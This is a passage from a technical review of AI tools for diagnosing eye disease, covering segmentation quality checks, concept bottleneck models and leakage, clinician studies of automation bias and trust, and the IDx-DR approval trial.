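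Reviewing masks can also show which kinds of eyes a system outlines poorly. In *A hierarchical deep learning approach with transparency and interpretability* (2021), Xu, Hu and colleagues had two glaucoma specialists judge their system's outlines on 400 photographs. An outline counted as incorrect if the error was large enough to affect the diagnosis. In 800 judgments, the specialists marked the cup outline incorrect 22 times, 15 of them because the disc was tilted, and the disc outline incorrect twice, both times because of atrophied tissue beside the disc. The developers could use these findings to choose new training photographs. But the specialists may have been lenient, because they were judging finished outlines and the system had learned from outlines that one of them drew. When the same two specialists outlined cups independently, the average Dice score between their outlines was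 0.87. Oladele and colleagues point out that such inconsistency directly affects the cup-to-disc ratio, so a mask can match its reference and still be doubtful.

### Warnings about masks and images

A screening programme can't have specialists review every mask, so software has to select the ones most likely to be wrong. The simplest checks look for impossible shapes, such as two discs or a cup that extends outside the disc. Telesco and Orlando (2026), in *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation*, trained a network to estimate a mask's Dice score from the mask alone, using training masks whose true scores they could calculate from experts' outlines.

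Across seven test sets, the estimated and true scores correlated at 0.91 for the disc and 0.74 for the cup. The average error for the cup was between 0.05 and 0.07 on six sets but 0.18 on RIM-ONE, where close cropping makes the disc look unusually large. Existing methods that also used the photograph had correlations of at most 0.61 for the cup. Telesco and Orlando suggest that including the photograph makes the estimate more vulnerable to changes in image appearance.

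Telesco and Orlando also warn that their network might give a low score to an unusual but correct mask, or a high score to a well-shaped mask in the wrong place. Goperma and colleagues' segmentation network would make the second problem worse, because it can only draw solid discs with the cup inside. Telesco and Orlando built their network to weight training examples, and it might flag too many masks if used to detect errors. When they discarded photographs with an estimated score below 0.3, only 8,453 of 16,200 remained. Those photographs had no expert outlines, so nobody knows how many of the discarded masks were bad.

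Another method is to train several segmentation networks and compare their masks. If five networks give VCDRs of 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.72, the referral depends on which network the clinic uses. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested many warning methods on three-dimensional radiology scans and found that the average Dice score between pairs of networks was consistently the best predictor of failure. De Fauw and colleagues' five tissue maps also differed widely when the scanner changed. However, networks trained on the same masks can make the same mistake, for example if the expert who drew those masks tended to make cups too large.

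A related method estimates Dice scores from the masks and maps of where the network is uncertain. In *Automatic quality control framework for more reliable integration* (2021), it did so with an average error of 0.049 and a correlation of 0.71. That test did not use retinal images either.

Software can also compare a new image's internal features with those of the training images and flag it if they are very different, but unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error. Telesco and Orlando's segmentation program had disc Dice scores of 0.96 to 0.98 on photographs from three unfamiliar sources, at least as good as its 0.95 and 0.96 on two familiar ones. On RIM-ONE, also unfamiliar, it scored 0.86. Flagging every unfamiliar source would have helped only with RIM-ONE. Other software checks whether a photograph is too blurred or dark to use. According to the review *Fundus Image Quality Assessment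 and Enhancement* (2025), such checks have succeeded in laboratories, but their use in clinics still needs exploring.

### The low-confidence zone in the 2021 glaucoma system

Xu and colleagues' system warns about borderline measurements. It works in four steps:

1. A direct classifier makes a preliminary diagnosis.
2. Segmentation networks outline the disc, the cup and any visible defects in the nerve fibre layer. If the preliminary diagnosis is glaucoma, the cup's outline comes from a network trained only on eyes with glaucoma. Otherwise it comes from one trained on all eyes.
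3. Software measures the cup-to-disc ratio in each of 360 directions and averages the results. It also compares the pattern around the disc with the average pattern of 500 normal eyes, which gives an ISNT score. A high score means that the rim is thick and thin in the usual places.
4. If there is a nerve fibre defect, the system diagnoses glaucoma. If not, it plots the average ratio against the ISNT score, and a dividing line separates glaucoma from normal eyes.

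The plot has a red zone for confident diagnoses of glaucoma, a green zone for confident diagnoses of a normal eye, and a yellow zone for low confidence. The ISNT score is most useful for mid-range ratios. Among eyes with an average ratio between 0.5 and 0.7, healthy eyes scored higher than those with glaucoma, which helps to identify healthy eyes with large cups.

| Photographs | Number | Wrong diagnoses | Error rate |
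|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, high confidence | 4,577 | 103 | 2.3% |
| Beijing, low confidence | 1,724 | 218 | 12.6% |
| Tibet and Ningxia, high confidence | 1,447 | 25 | 1.7% |
| Tibet and Ningxia, low confidence | 517 | 82 | 15.9% |

A clinic that rechecked only the low-confidence photographs would have reviewed 27% of the total and found 70% of the wrong diagnoses. This is more direct evidence than a correlation with Dice scores, because it is based on errors that affect patients. But the team had already excluded 835 of the original 9,100 photographs because of poor quality or disagreement between the two specialists, and these are among the cases where a clinic would most need a warning.

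The yellow zone doesn't help when a mask is so wrong that it moves a healthy eye past yellow and into the red. The preliminary diagnosis can also be a problem, because it determines which network outlines the cup. Choosing the network this way apparently helps overall, since the average ratio was more accurate than with either cup network alone. But if the preliminary diagnosis is wrong, the cup's outline may be wrong in the same direction, and a doctor could take the ratio as independent support for the diagnosis that influenced it.

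### Concept bottleneck models and the knee experiment

Developers also argue that correcting a faulty step will repair the diagnosis. Most experiments on this use concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe as two functions applied in turn:

predicted features = g(image)

answer = f(predicted features)

The features can be yes-or-no findings, grades or, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes, continuous quantities, so a VCDR would qualify. Training requires images labelled with both the features and the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three methods:

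- In independent training, g learns to predict the features from images, while f learns to predict the answer from the true features. In use, f receives predicted features instead, including their errors.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. This lets f adapt to g's usual mistakes.
- In joint training, both learn together by reducing answer loss + λ × feature loss. If λ is small, g can distort the features in whatever way improves the answer.

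De Fauw and colleagues' OCT system is closest to the sequential kind, because its classification network was trained on the segmentation network's maps. DeepSeeNet is closer to the independent kind, because its scoring rule was derived from human graders' readings.

Koh and colleagues tested the methods on 36,369 knee X-rays. The models predicted ten features, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The root mean square error was 0.42 to 0.44 for all three methods and 0.44 for a network that predicted the grade directly. The team then replaced predicted features with the true ones, always in the same order. Replacing two features reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best when all ten were replaced, as expected, since its second part had learned from true features.

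The team took the corrected values from the dataset, where most came from a single radiologist's reading, rather than asking a radiologist to make the corrections. The task was also unusually well suited to correction, because radiologists use these same features to assign the arthritis grade. A corrected VCDR would do much less to determine whether a patient has glaucoma.

One joint model got slightly worse when the team corrected its features. Its λ was only 0.01, so training had given the features little weight, and the model's scores had drifted from the features' stated meanings.

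### Why a true correction can make the answer worse

Leakage occurs when a predicted feature carries information about the diagnosis beyond what its name says. Suppose that 100 eyes all have large cups, and 60 of them have glaucoma. A model predicts a single feature, "large cup", as a score from 0 to 1, and diagnoses glaucoma if the score is above 0.5. During joint training, it has learned to lower the score when the nerve fibre layer looks healthy:

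| Nerve fibre layer | Score for "large cup" | Eyes with glaucoma | Healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly damaged | 0.9 | 50 | 5 |
| Looks healthy | 0.4 | 10 | 35 |

The model diagnoses 85 of the 100 eyes correctly. But every cup is large, so the 45 scores of 0.4 are wrong. If a doctor changes each of them to 1, the model diagnoses glaucoma in all 100 eyes. This fixes ten diagnoses but makes 35 correct ones wrong, so accuracy falls to 60%. Although each new score describes the cup correctly, the changes remove the information about the nerve fibres that the old scores carried.

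*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true features. The true feature is the same for all 100 eyes, so the best possible accuracy is 60%, and the leakage is 25 percentage points. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) gave an early sign that feature names can mislead. It used methods similar to heat maps and found that the predicted features did not correspond to meaningful parts of the images.

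A ratio calculated from a mask is less prone to leakage, because the network can change the ratio only by moving an edge that a doctor can inspect. Leakage is still possible, as the two cup networks in Xu and colleagues' system show.

An incomplete correction can also do harm, even without leakage. In the earlier example, the program draws both the cup and the disc 16 pixels too tall. The errors partly cancel, so the ratio is 0.63 instead of 0.60. If a doctor corrects only the disc, the ratio becomes 136 / 200, or 0.68. With a referral limit of 0.65, this accurate correction leads to an unnecessary referral that the original measurements would have avoided. Correcting the cup as well would restore the ratio to 0.60.

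### Remedies and their side effects

Some remedies try to remove the extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a part to the model that predicts each internal representation from the one feature it should stand for, which discourages the representation from storing anything else. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises extra information during training. In its simulated tests, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of features. Models restricted to yes-or-no features also leaked little, but their accuracy started much lower and rose slowly over the first few corrections.

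*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that removing leakage is often unnecessary. Several models that allow leakage respond to corrections as well as or better than models with very little leakage. According to the paper, leakage can be harmless if a correction leaves the extra information in place and the information about each feature stays in the part of the model that the correction changes.

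Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting the paper's formal conditions and still get much worse after a correction. The final step may have learned to combine a wrong feature with other information in a way that works, so correcting the feature breaks the combination.

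They then trained models to identify 200 bird species from 50 features and corrected the features one at a time, in 512 different orders. Training the models to do well with all 50 features corrected made complete correction safe on average. But in 91% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss, which reduced this figure to 51%. The average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Both are small, since giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 adds about 0.1 to the loss. The increases tended to be larger when the features left out more of what distinguishes the species, which is a concern for glaucoma, where the VCDR leaves out a lot.

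A model can also avoid harmful corrections by hardly responding to corrections at all. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore separate harm from benefit:

loss after correction = loss before + harm − benefit

Suppose two models each start with a loss of 0.50. In the first, corrections do 0.10 of harm and 0.30 of benefit, so the loss falls to 0.30. In the second, they do 0.02 of harm and 0.10 of benefit, so the loss falls only to 0.42. A developer who looked only at harm would choose the second model, which is less useful.

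This happened with breast ultrasound scans, in which experts had described features of each lump, such as its margin and orientation. Lai and colleagues compared training on the average result of possible corrections with training on the worst result. Starting from the same predictions, the worst-case method reduced harm, but the benefit it lost outweighed the harm it prevented in all 21 comparisons. They also repeated the bird experiment with Verghese and colleagues' penalty. For all 80 sets of features tested, the penalty reduced harm but increased the loss, almost entirely because the models made worse predictions before any correction. Verghese and colleagues had found that accuracy dropped by only 0.1 percentage points, so the penalty probably affected the models' probabilities more than their final answers.

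### Correcting findings in retinal photographs

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, tested corrections on fundus photographs. Their model predicted whether each of six signs of diabetic retinopathy was present, including microaneurysms, haemorrhages and new vessels. A simple statistical model then graded the disease from these six scores. They replaced wrong predictions with very high scores if the sign was present and very low scores if it was absent.

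| Corrections | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Wrong findings in all test photographs | 54.0% | 59.0% |
| Wrong findings only where the grade was wrong | 64.6% | 69.4% |

Balanced accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for the separate grades. A clinic could not reproduce the strong result in the last row, because nobody would know in advance which grades were wrong. Comparing the rows suggests that the corrections fixed the grades of roughly a tenth of the photographs and made about as many correct grades wrong.

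Leakage is one possible explanation. The severity of retinopathy depends partly on the number of lesions. If the haemorrhage score was higher in eyes with more haemorrhages, the second model could use it as a rough count, and replacing it with a fixed value would destroy that information. If a system displayed an actual count, a doctor could correct it without losing this information. Storås and Sundgaard did not test either idea.

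Simulated corrections have helped in other medical tasks, though the gains varied widely. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), they raised the AUC by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The researchers again had to know which features were wrong. In *TRACE* (2026), which assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, corrections helped most in the patient groups where the model had done worst without them.

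Son, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable and interactive deep learning algorithm*, built a system that lets the user change findings directly. They trained it on photographs from a collection of 103,262 that 57 ophthalmologists had labelled. It scores 15 findings, such as drusen, haemorrhage and glaucomatous change in the disc, and uses them to diagnose eight diseases. For each finding and disease, it calculates a ratio:

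attribution ratio = odds of the disease if the finding is surely present / odds if it is surely absent

Suppose that haemorrhage has the maximum score, the probability of diabetic retinopathy is 0.80, and the odds ratio for haemorrhage is 20. The odds of retinopathy are 0.80 / 0.20, or 4. If the user decides that the "haemorrhage" is a stain on the lens and sets its score to the minimum, the odds fall to 4 / 20, or 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.17.

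The disease step receives a long list of internal features for each of the 15 findings, not just a score. Changing a score alters only the features that determine it, and the rest can carry useful detail. For example, the training labels did not distinguish between types of haemorrhage, but the internal features for haemorrhage formed separate clusters for diabetic retinopathy, blocked retinal veins and neovascular AMD. This resembles the harmless kind of leakage, because a correction leaves the extra information in place. But if the model mistook a stain for a finding, traces of the stain in the remaining features may still affect the diagnosis after the score is corrected.

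Son and colleagues give two examples in which changing a finding's score corrected the diagnosis. Lowering the score for haemorrhage removed a false diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and raising the score for glaucomatous disc change recovered a diagnosis of suspected glaucoma that the system had missed. They did not report how often such changes help or harm in a large set of patients. They found that the system's links between findings and diseases resembled those in the ophthalmologists' labels, but these links are averages across patients and don't guarantee that a correction will help a particular patient.

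Both retinal studies corrected whether a finding was present. Neither measured how many diagnoses became right or wrong after someone redrew a cup, split two merged drusen or changed a VCDR. A fixed rule such as the AREDS scale needs no such experiment, because a complete correction gives exactly the score that the true markers imply. When a trained network makes the diagnosis from the measurements, the expected benefit is inferred from studies of knees, birds and tumours, and Storås and Sundgaard's results are a reason to test it on eyes before relying on it.

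## Studies of clinicians working with and without the system

In most of the correction experiments, the researchers already knew which measurements were wrong. A clinician has to decide without that knowledge whether to accept a measurement, change it or ignore it. Studies of clinicians' "trust" in a program measure at least four different outcomes:

- Stated confidence is how sure clinicians say they are of a diagnosis, or how much they say they trust the program.
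- Agreement is how often their diagnosis matches the program's.
- Accuracy is how often their final diagnosis matches the reference standard.
- Rejection of wrong advice is how often they reach the right diagnosis when the program's is wrong.

Doctors' accuracy and their agreement with a program can rise while they reject fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 60% of patients correctly, then starts copying a program that diagnoses 75% correctly. The doctor's agreement with the program rises to 100% and accuracy rises to 75%, but the doctor now rejects none of the program's mistakes.

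### Outlines that raised trust and lowered accuracy

*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured all four outcomes with De Fauw and colleagues' OCT system, which diagnoses from a map of the tissues. Thirty optometrists at Moorfields each diagnosed 30 patients. For ten patients, they saw only the OCT scan, a photograph and basic details such as age. For another ten, they also saw the system's probability for each diagnosis. For the remaining ten, they saw all of this plus the system's coloured outlines on all 128 slices of the scan.

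The optometrists' diagnoses matched the reference standard 81% of the time without help, 75% when they saw the system's diagnosis and 68% when they also saw its outlines. The team deliberately chose many patients for whom the system's answer was wrong or ambiguous, so the drop from 81% doesn't show that the system makes clinicians less accurate in ordinary use. The difference between showing the diagnosis alone and showing it with outlines is more informative.

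| Outcome | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in the system | Lower | Higher |
| Gave the same diagnosis as the system | 257 of 300 (86%) | 227 of 300 (76%) |
| Matched the reference standard | 224 of 300 (75%) | 204 of 300 (68%) |
| Right when the system was right | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| Right when the system was wrong | 25 of 90 (28%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

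When shown outlines, the optometrists said they trusted the system more, but they agreed with it less and were less accurate. They were slightly better at rejecting wrong advice, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Their confidence in their own diagnoses hardly changed.

Two patients account for 16 of the 25 correct diagnoses lost when the system was right. The system correctly diagnosed one of them as normal, but its outlines marked small areas of epiretinal membrane, a thin film of scar tissue on the retina, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. For a similar patient shown without outlines, 29 of the 30 said normal. The system correctly diagnosed the other patient with dry AMD, but its outlines marked small pockets of fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed neovascular AMD.

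The outlines may have been accurate. The people who drew the training masks were told to mark every trace of membrane, while the classification network learned from clinical diagnoses, in which a trace often doesn't count as disease. The optometrists could see the traces but not how the classification network weighted them. An accurate mask can therefore lead a clinician to the wrong diagnosis, even when it is exactly what the system used. Carmichael and colleagues add that a specialist could reasonably defend the alternative diagnosis for either patient, so some of these "errors" may reflect the reference standard.

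The experiment's main weakness is that each format used different patients. The team matched them for diagnosis and difficulty, but ten patients per format are too few to reliably average out the remaining differences, even with 30 optometrists. The figures for wrong advice come from only three patients per format. Showing the same scans with outlines to half the optometrists and without them to the other half would have separated the effect of the outlines from the differences between patients.

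More experienced optometrists were more confident and trusted the system less, but they were not significantly more accurate.

### DeepSeeNet's grades and 24 clinicians

*AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Keenan and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments on a program that reports markers. In it, 24 clinicians from 12 institutions, 13 of them retina specialists and 11 other ophthalmologists, graded the same 240 patients with and without DeepSeeNet. The patients came from AREDS, with 40 at each severity level from 0 to 5.

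The clinicians graded patients in four rounds. In the first two, each clinician graded every patient once, half of them with the system's help. After a month's break, the team shuffled the patients and changed their identification numbers, and the clinicians graded everyone again, this time with the system's help for the other half. The team also reversed the order of assisted and unassisted grading between rounds so that practice would not favour either.

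The main measure was F1, averaged over the possible grades and multiplied by 100. Random guessing among six equally common severity levels would score about 17.

| What the clinicians graded | Mean F1 alone | Mean F1 with help | Assisted clinicians who scored below the program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | 37.7 | 45.5 | 19 of 24 |
| Drusen size | 59.8 | 66.2 | 17 of 24 |
| Pigment abnormalities | 68.1 | 75.0 | 19 of 24 |
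| Late AMD | 57.0 | 61.3 | 6 of 24 at most |

The gain for late AMD could be due to chance, but the other gains are too consistent for that. The one clinician who did not improve on severity scored almost the same both times. Specialists gained about as much as the other ophthalmologists. The largest gain was at severity level 3, where F1 rose from 23 to 34. The team attributes this mostly to better grading of drusen and pigment.

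The program alone had an F1 of 47.6 for severity, so the clinicians would have scored slightly higher on average by copying it every time. With its help, they closed about four-fifths of the gap between their unaided score and the program's. Copying only some of its answers could produce the same gain as careful judgement, so the gain is not evidence that the clinicians knew when to trust the program.

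The late AMD results are more encouraging. Eighteen of the 24 clinicians did better than the program, which had missed more than a third of late cases in its original test, so they evidently did not copy all of its grades. But the averages combine patients the program graded correctly with those it got wrong, so they cannot show how often clinicians correctly overruled it.

*Towards Accountable AI-Assisted Eye Disease Diagnosis* (Chen, Keenan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the help clinicians received as "AI predictions" and explains that DeepSeeNet predicts both the individual markers and the overall severity. Neither version mentions outlines or heat maps. No group of clinicians received a severity score without the marker grades, so the score alone might have raised accuracy just as much.

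DeepSeeNet also saved time, but probably less than the journal article reports. In the first round, clinicians took an estimated 39.8 seconds per patient without help and 10.3 seconds less with it. For the later rounds, the article reports savings of 6.9 to 8.6 seconds, while a preprint of the same study by Chen and colleagues reports 1.7 to 3.3 seconds. The preprint is almost certainly right. The article's figures seem to be the amounts by which the first-round saving shrank, because subtracting them from 10.3 leaves 1.7 to 3.4 seconds. The 2024 version also reports that clinicians in the fourth round took an average of about 26 seconds without help and 23 with it. Much of the initial advantage therefore disappeared as the clinicians got used to the task.

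The patients came from the same trial as DeepSeeNet's training photographs, so DeepSeeNet may have been more accurate on them than it would be on other patients. On patients from Singapore, its F1 for severity was only 39, close to what the unaided clinicians scored on the American patients. The comparison is rough because the two groups of patients differ, but it suggests that DeepSeeNet would help clinicians in Singapore less.

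The team then trained the program further on 70% of 39,916 AREDS2 photographs to make DeepSeeNet+. This raised F1 to 52 on the Singapore patients and from 52 to about 64 on AREDS2 patients, but made no real difference on the original 240. Grading of level 2 in Singapore got worse. No clinicians worked with DeepSeeNet+, so it is not known how much of the improvement would carry over to their decisions.

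### Highlighted regions for early diabetic retinopathy

To find out whether an explanation helps, a study has to compare it with the same diagnosis shown without one. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, did this for early diabetic retinopathy, using a network that builds its diagnosis from small pieces of a fundus photograph:

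1. The network treats the photograph, 512 pixels across, as many overlapping squares, each 33 pixels wide.
2. It gives each square a score for how strongly that square alone suggests retinopathy. Together the scores form an evidence map.
3. It averages the scores and converts the result into a probability of disease.

Training adds a penalty for the size of the scores:

total loss = diagnosis loss + λ × sum of the sizes of all the scores

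The penalty pushes most scores towards zero, so only a few squares stand out. The software then draws boxes around the highest-scoring squares, up to a maximum of 12.

An evidence map can look like a coarse lesion mask, but it provides different information:

| | Evidence map | Lesion mask |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for training | The diagnosis of each photograph | Outlines of lesions |
| Meaning of a marked area | It raises the probability of disease | It shows a named lesion |
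| Possible measurements | None of clinical use | Number, size and area of lesions |
| Does the diagnosis depend on it? | Yes | Only in some designs |

Unlike an ordinary heat map, the map is a step in the calculation, but it doesn't identify what the network found. Djoumessi and colleagues list drusen among the contents of the highlighted squares, although drusen are a sign of AMD, not diabetic retinopathy. A mask with named lesions would have made such a mismatch easier to notice.

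On 65 photographs that ophthalmologists had annotated, about 95% of the boxes contained a lesion, compared with 66% for boxes from a heat-map method applied to an ordinary network. The figure was lower in mild disease, at 78%. The team did not measure how many lesions the boxes missed, so clinicians can't assume that an unmarked area is healthy.

Six ophthalmologists then judged photographs with no help, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with the prediction, confidence and boxes. Each task used 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild disease and moderate disease. The team chose the photographs so that the network was right on exactly 75% of them.

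| | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 57% | 84% | 82% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48% | 62% | 73% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes added three percentage points overall, which could be chance. They added 11 points for mild disease, where lesions are hardest to find, but that was not statistically significant either. The stronger result is that the ophthalmologists saved about four seconds per photograph only when they had the boxes, probably because the boxes helped them find the places worth inspecting.

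Practice could explain part of the time saved. The paper numbers the three tasks in the order shown in the table and does not describe varying that order. Chen's clinicians became 12 to 14 seconds faster at working without help after their first round. But practice alone would not easily explain why the ophthalmologists were no faster in the second task than in the first. Three of the six co-wrote the paper, so they may have known the boxes better than an ordinary user.

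Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the network's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions. The evidence is weak because the network was wrong on only 15 photographs per task. On these, the six readers gave 90 judgements for each kind of help, too few to rule out a drop in accuracy of ten percentage points.

The team also showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the network had wrongly flagged with high confidence. The boxes typically contained abnormalities such as microaneurysms or exudates, but too few for the clinicians to diagnose retinopathy. The system at Moorfields similarly pointed to real traces of membrane that did not amount to a diagnosis.

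### Following a wrong number

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's answer despite good evidence against it. Anchoring is a related effect, in which seeing a number shifts a person's own estimate towards it. A program that reports measurements could cause both.

One way to measure the pull is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (program's estimate − first estimate)

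Suppose a doctor first estimates a VCDR of 0.60, sees 0.72 from a program and settles on 0.66. The doctor has moved 0.06 of the 0.12 between the two estimates, which gives the program's estimate a weight of 0.5. Averaging is reasonable if the two estimates are independent and about equally accurate. It is a mistake if the doctor can see that the program drew the cup's edge in the wrong place. With a referral limit of 0.65, that mistake would send a healthy patient for tests.

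The closest experiment to this situation comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a program's estimates. Both times, they did half of the images under a time limit.

The program improved the experts' estimates on average, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right without it switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. The program's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts under time pressure did not abandon correct answers more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

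Experts relied on the program less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. High confidence in an assisted diagnosis may therefore partly reflect the program's influence, so it is a poor sign of sound judgement. Rosbach and colleagues varied the help and the time limit but not the kind of explanation, so their experiment does not show whether outlines of the counted cells would have helped the experts reject bad estimates.

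Wrong advice can do much more damage than this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. As the review notes, the suggestions were simulated, so these figures do not predict how often a real program would mislead radiologists.

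How researchers introduce a program may explain some of the difference between studies. The radiologists first saw a run of entirely correct advice, while Djoumessi's team warned the ophthalmologists that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. Clinicians who have used an accurate program for a year are probably more like the radiologists.

Reporting only average accuracy can hide many new mistakes, even when the average rises a lot. In *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians* (2025), four doctors without training in ophthalmology judged fundus photographs before and after seeing an AI system's advice. Their average accuracy rose from 44% to 65%. Across the four doctors, 751 judgements improved and 189 got worse. The doctors may have changed some of these judgements for reasons other than the AI's advice.

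### Combining a resident's ratio with the program's

A program can also catch disease that a clinician misses, even if it doesn't change the clinician's mind. *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* (2025) compared the results of software that measures the cup-to-disc ratio with the judgements of ophthalmology residents (doctors in training) who had examined the patients in person. The study included 245 patients, 46 of whom had suspected glaucoma according to the reference standard.

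| Who flags the patient | Suspected cases found, of 46 | False alarms, of 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 23 | 19 |
| Software | 29 | 11 |
| Either one | 37 | 27 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages. Flagging a patient when either the resident or the software flagged them found 14 more suspected cases than the residents alone, but also produced eight more false alarms. The combination is useful because the two evidently missed different patients.

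The researchers combined the residents' and software's answers by a fixed rule, so the results don't depend on how much residents trusted the software. Residents who saw the software's ratio might have corrected some of their mistakes, or abandoned some correct diagnoses that the software missed. The software also rejected 38% of all the patients' photographs as too poor to measure, while residents recorded a ratio for 95% of patients. The table includes only patients with a ratio from every source, so it leaves out those for whom the software gave none.

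Studies of OCT fluid also often compare software with unaided readers. Michl, Gerendas and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of AI‐based retinal fluid monitoring in neovascular age‐related macular degeneration*, compared automated fluid measurements with manual assessments by several kinds of eye professional. The study tests whether the software could replace a manual reading, not whether it improves a user's decisions.

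### What clinicians ask for

In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (2020), ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists rated heat maps from 13 methods on 60 OCT scans, from 0 for no relevance to 5 for full relevance. Integrated Gradients, a common method for retinal images, had a median rating of 2.5. The researchers had rescaled each clinician's ratings, so the score is better for comparing methods than for judging whether any of them is good enough. The clinicians did not use the maps to make diagnoses, so their ratings do not show whether the maps would improve decisions. The Moorfields experiment suggests that people may like an explanation that makes them less accurate.

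*Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) studied opinions and performance together. The system helps ophthalmology residents diagnose neovascular AMD on OCT. One network, trained on recordings of experts' eye movements, shows residents a heat map of where specialists would probably look. A separate vision-language model drafts a list of markers, such as fluid and drusen, for the resident to edit.

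In the first study, neither kind of help made the 11 residents faster while they were using it. In a second study, eight residents used both together and made 40% more correct diagnoses per minute, without becoming less accurate. They also spent 67% less time editing their comments. It is hard to tell how much combining the two contributed, because both studies were small and one tested them separately while the other tested them together.

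In the first study, the drafts also led residents to record more markers per eye with AMD, 5.8 compared with 2.3 without a draft. The longer lists may be more complete, but they may also include markers that the residents would not have reported on their own and did not check carefully. In the second study, residents kept about 86% of the suggested markers, but this measures their agreement with the system, not whether the markers were there.

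Residents repeatedly asked Li and colleagues for three changes. They wanted to look at the scan before getting any help, to see two or three precise spots instead of a diffuse overlay, and to click on a marker in the text to see the part of the scan that supported it. The first change might reduce anchoring, since residents would form an opinion before seeing the system's. The third would link the heat map to the text, which currently come from different models, so a bright area doesn't show why the draft mentions fluid. The team has not yet tested whether this link would help residents reject a marker that isn't in the scan.

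## Trials and use of approved devices

A clinician can check a lesion or a measurement only if the product displays it. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore in the US, detects each type of lesion separately but reports only whether the patient needs a referral. In 2018 it became the first device in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

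### Lesion detectors behind a single answer

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy:

1. Check the images. The system needs four fundus photographs, two of each eye, and tells the operator to retake any that are too poor.
2. Find the lesions. Separate detectors look for microaneurysms, haemorrhages, exudates and other signs. The developers trained them on more than a million small patches of retinal photographs.
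3. Combine the results. Another algorithm, trained separately, turns the detectors' outputs into one answer: whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.

The user doesn't see the second step. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, states that the software returns the image quality and the presence or absence of disease. The FDA (2026) cleared a rival product, iPredict-DR, in July 2026. The manufacturer's summary, enclosed with the clearance letter, lists the same three outputs for both systems: disease detected, disease not detected, or insufficient image quality.

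The detectors may still help the manufacturer trace faults, but later products were not required to have them. In its comparison of the two systems, the iPredict-DR manufacturer describes both as deep learning software for detecting signs of disease and does not mention separate lesion detectors.

### The 2018 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and OCT scans of the same patients. Three graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged the photographs, and their majority vote was the reference standard. A patient counted as having the disease if either eye showed at least moderate retinopathy or macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina.

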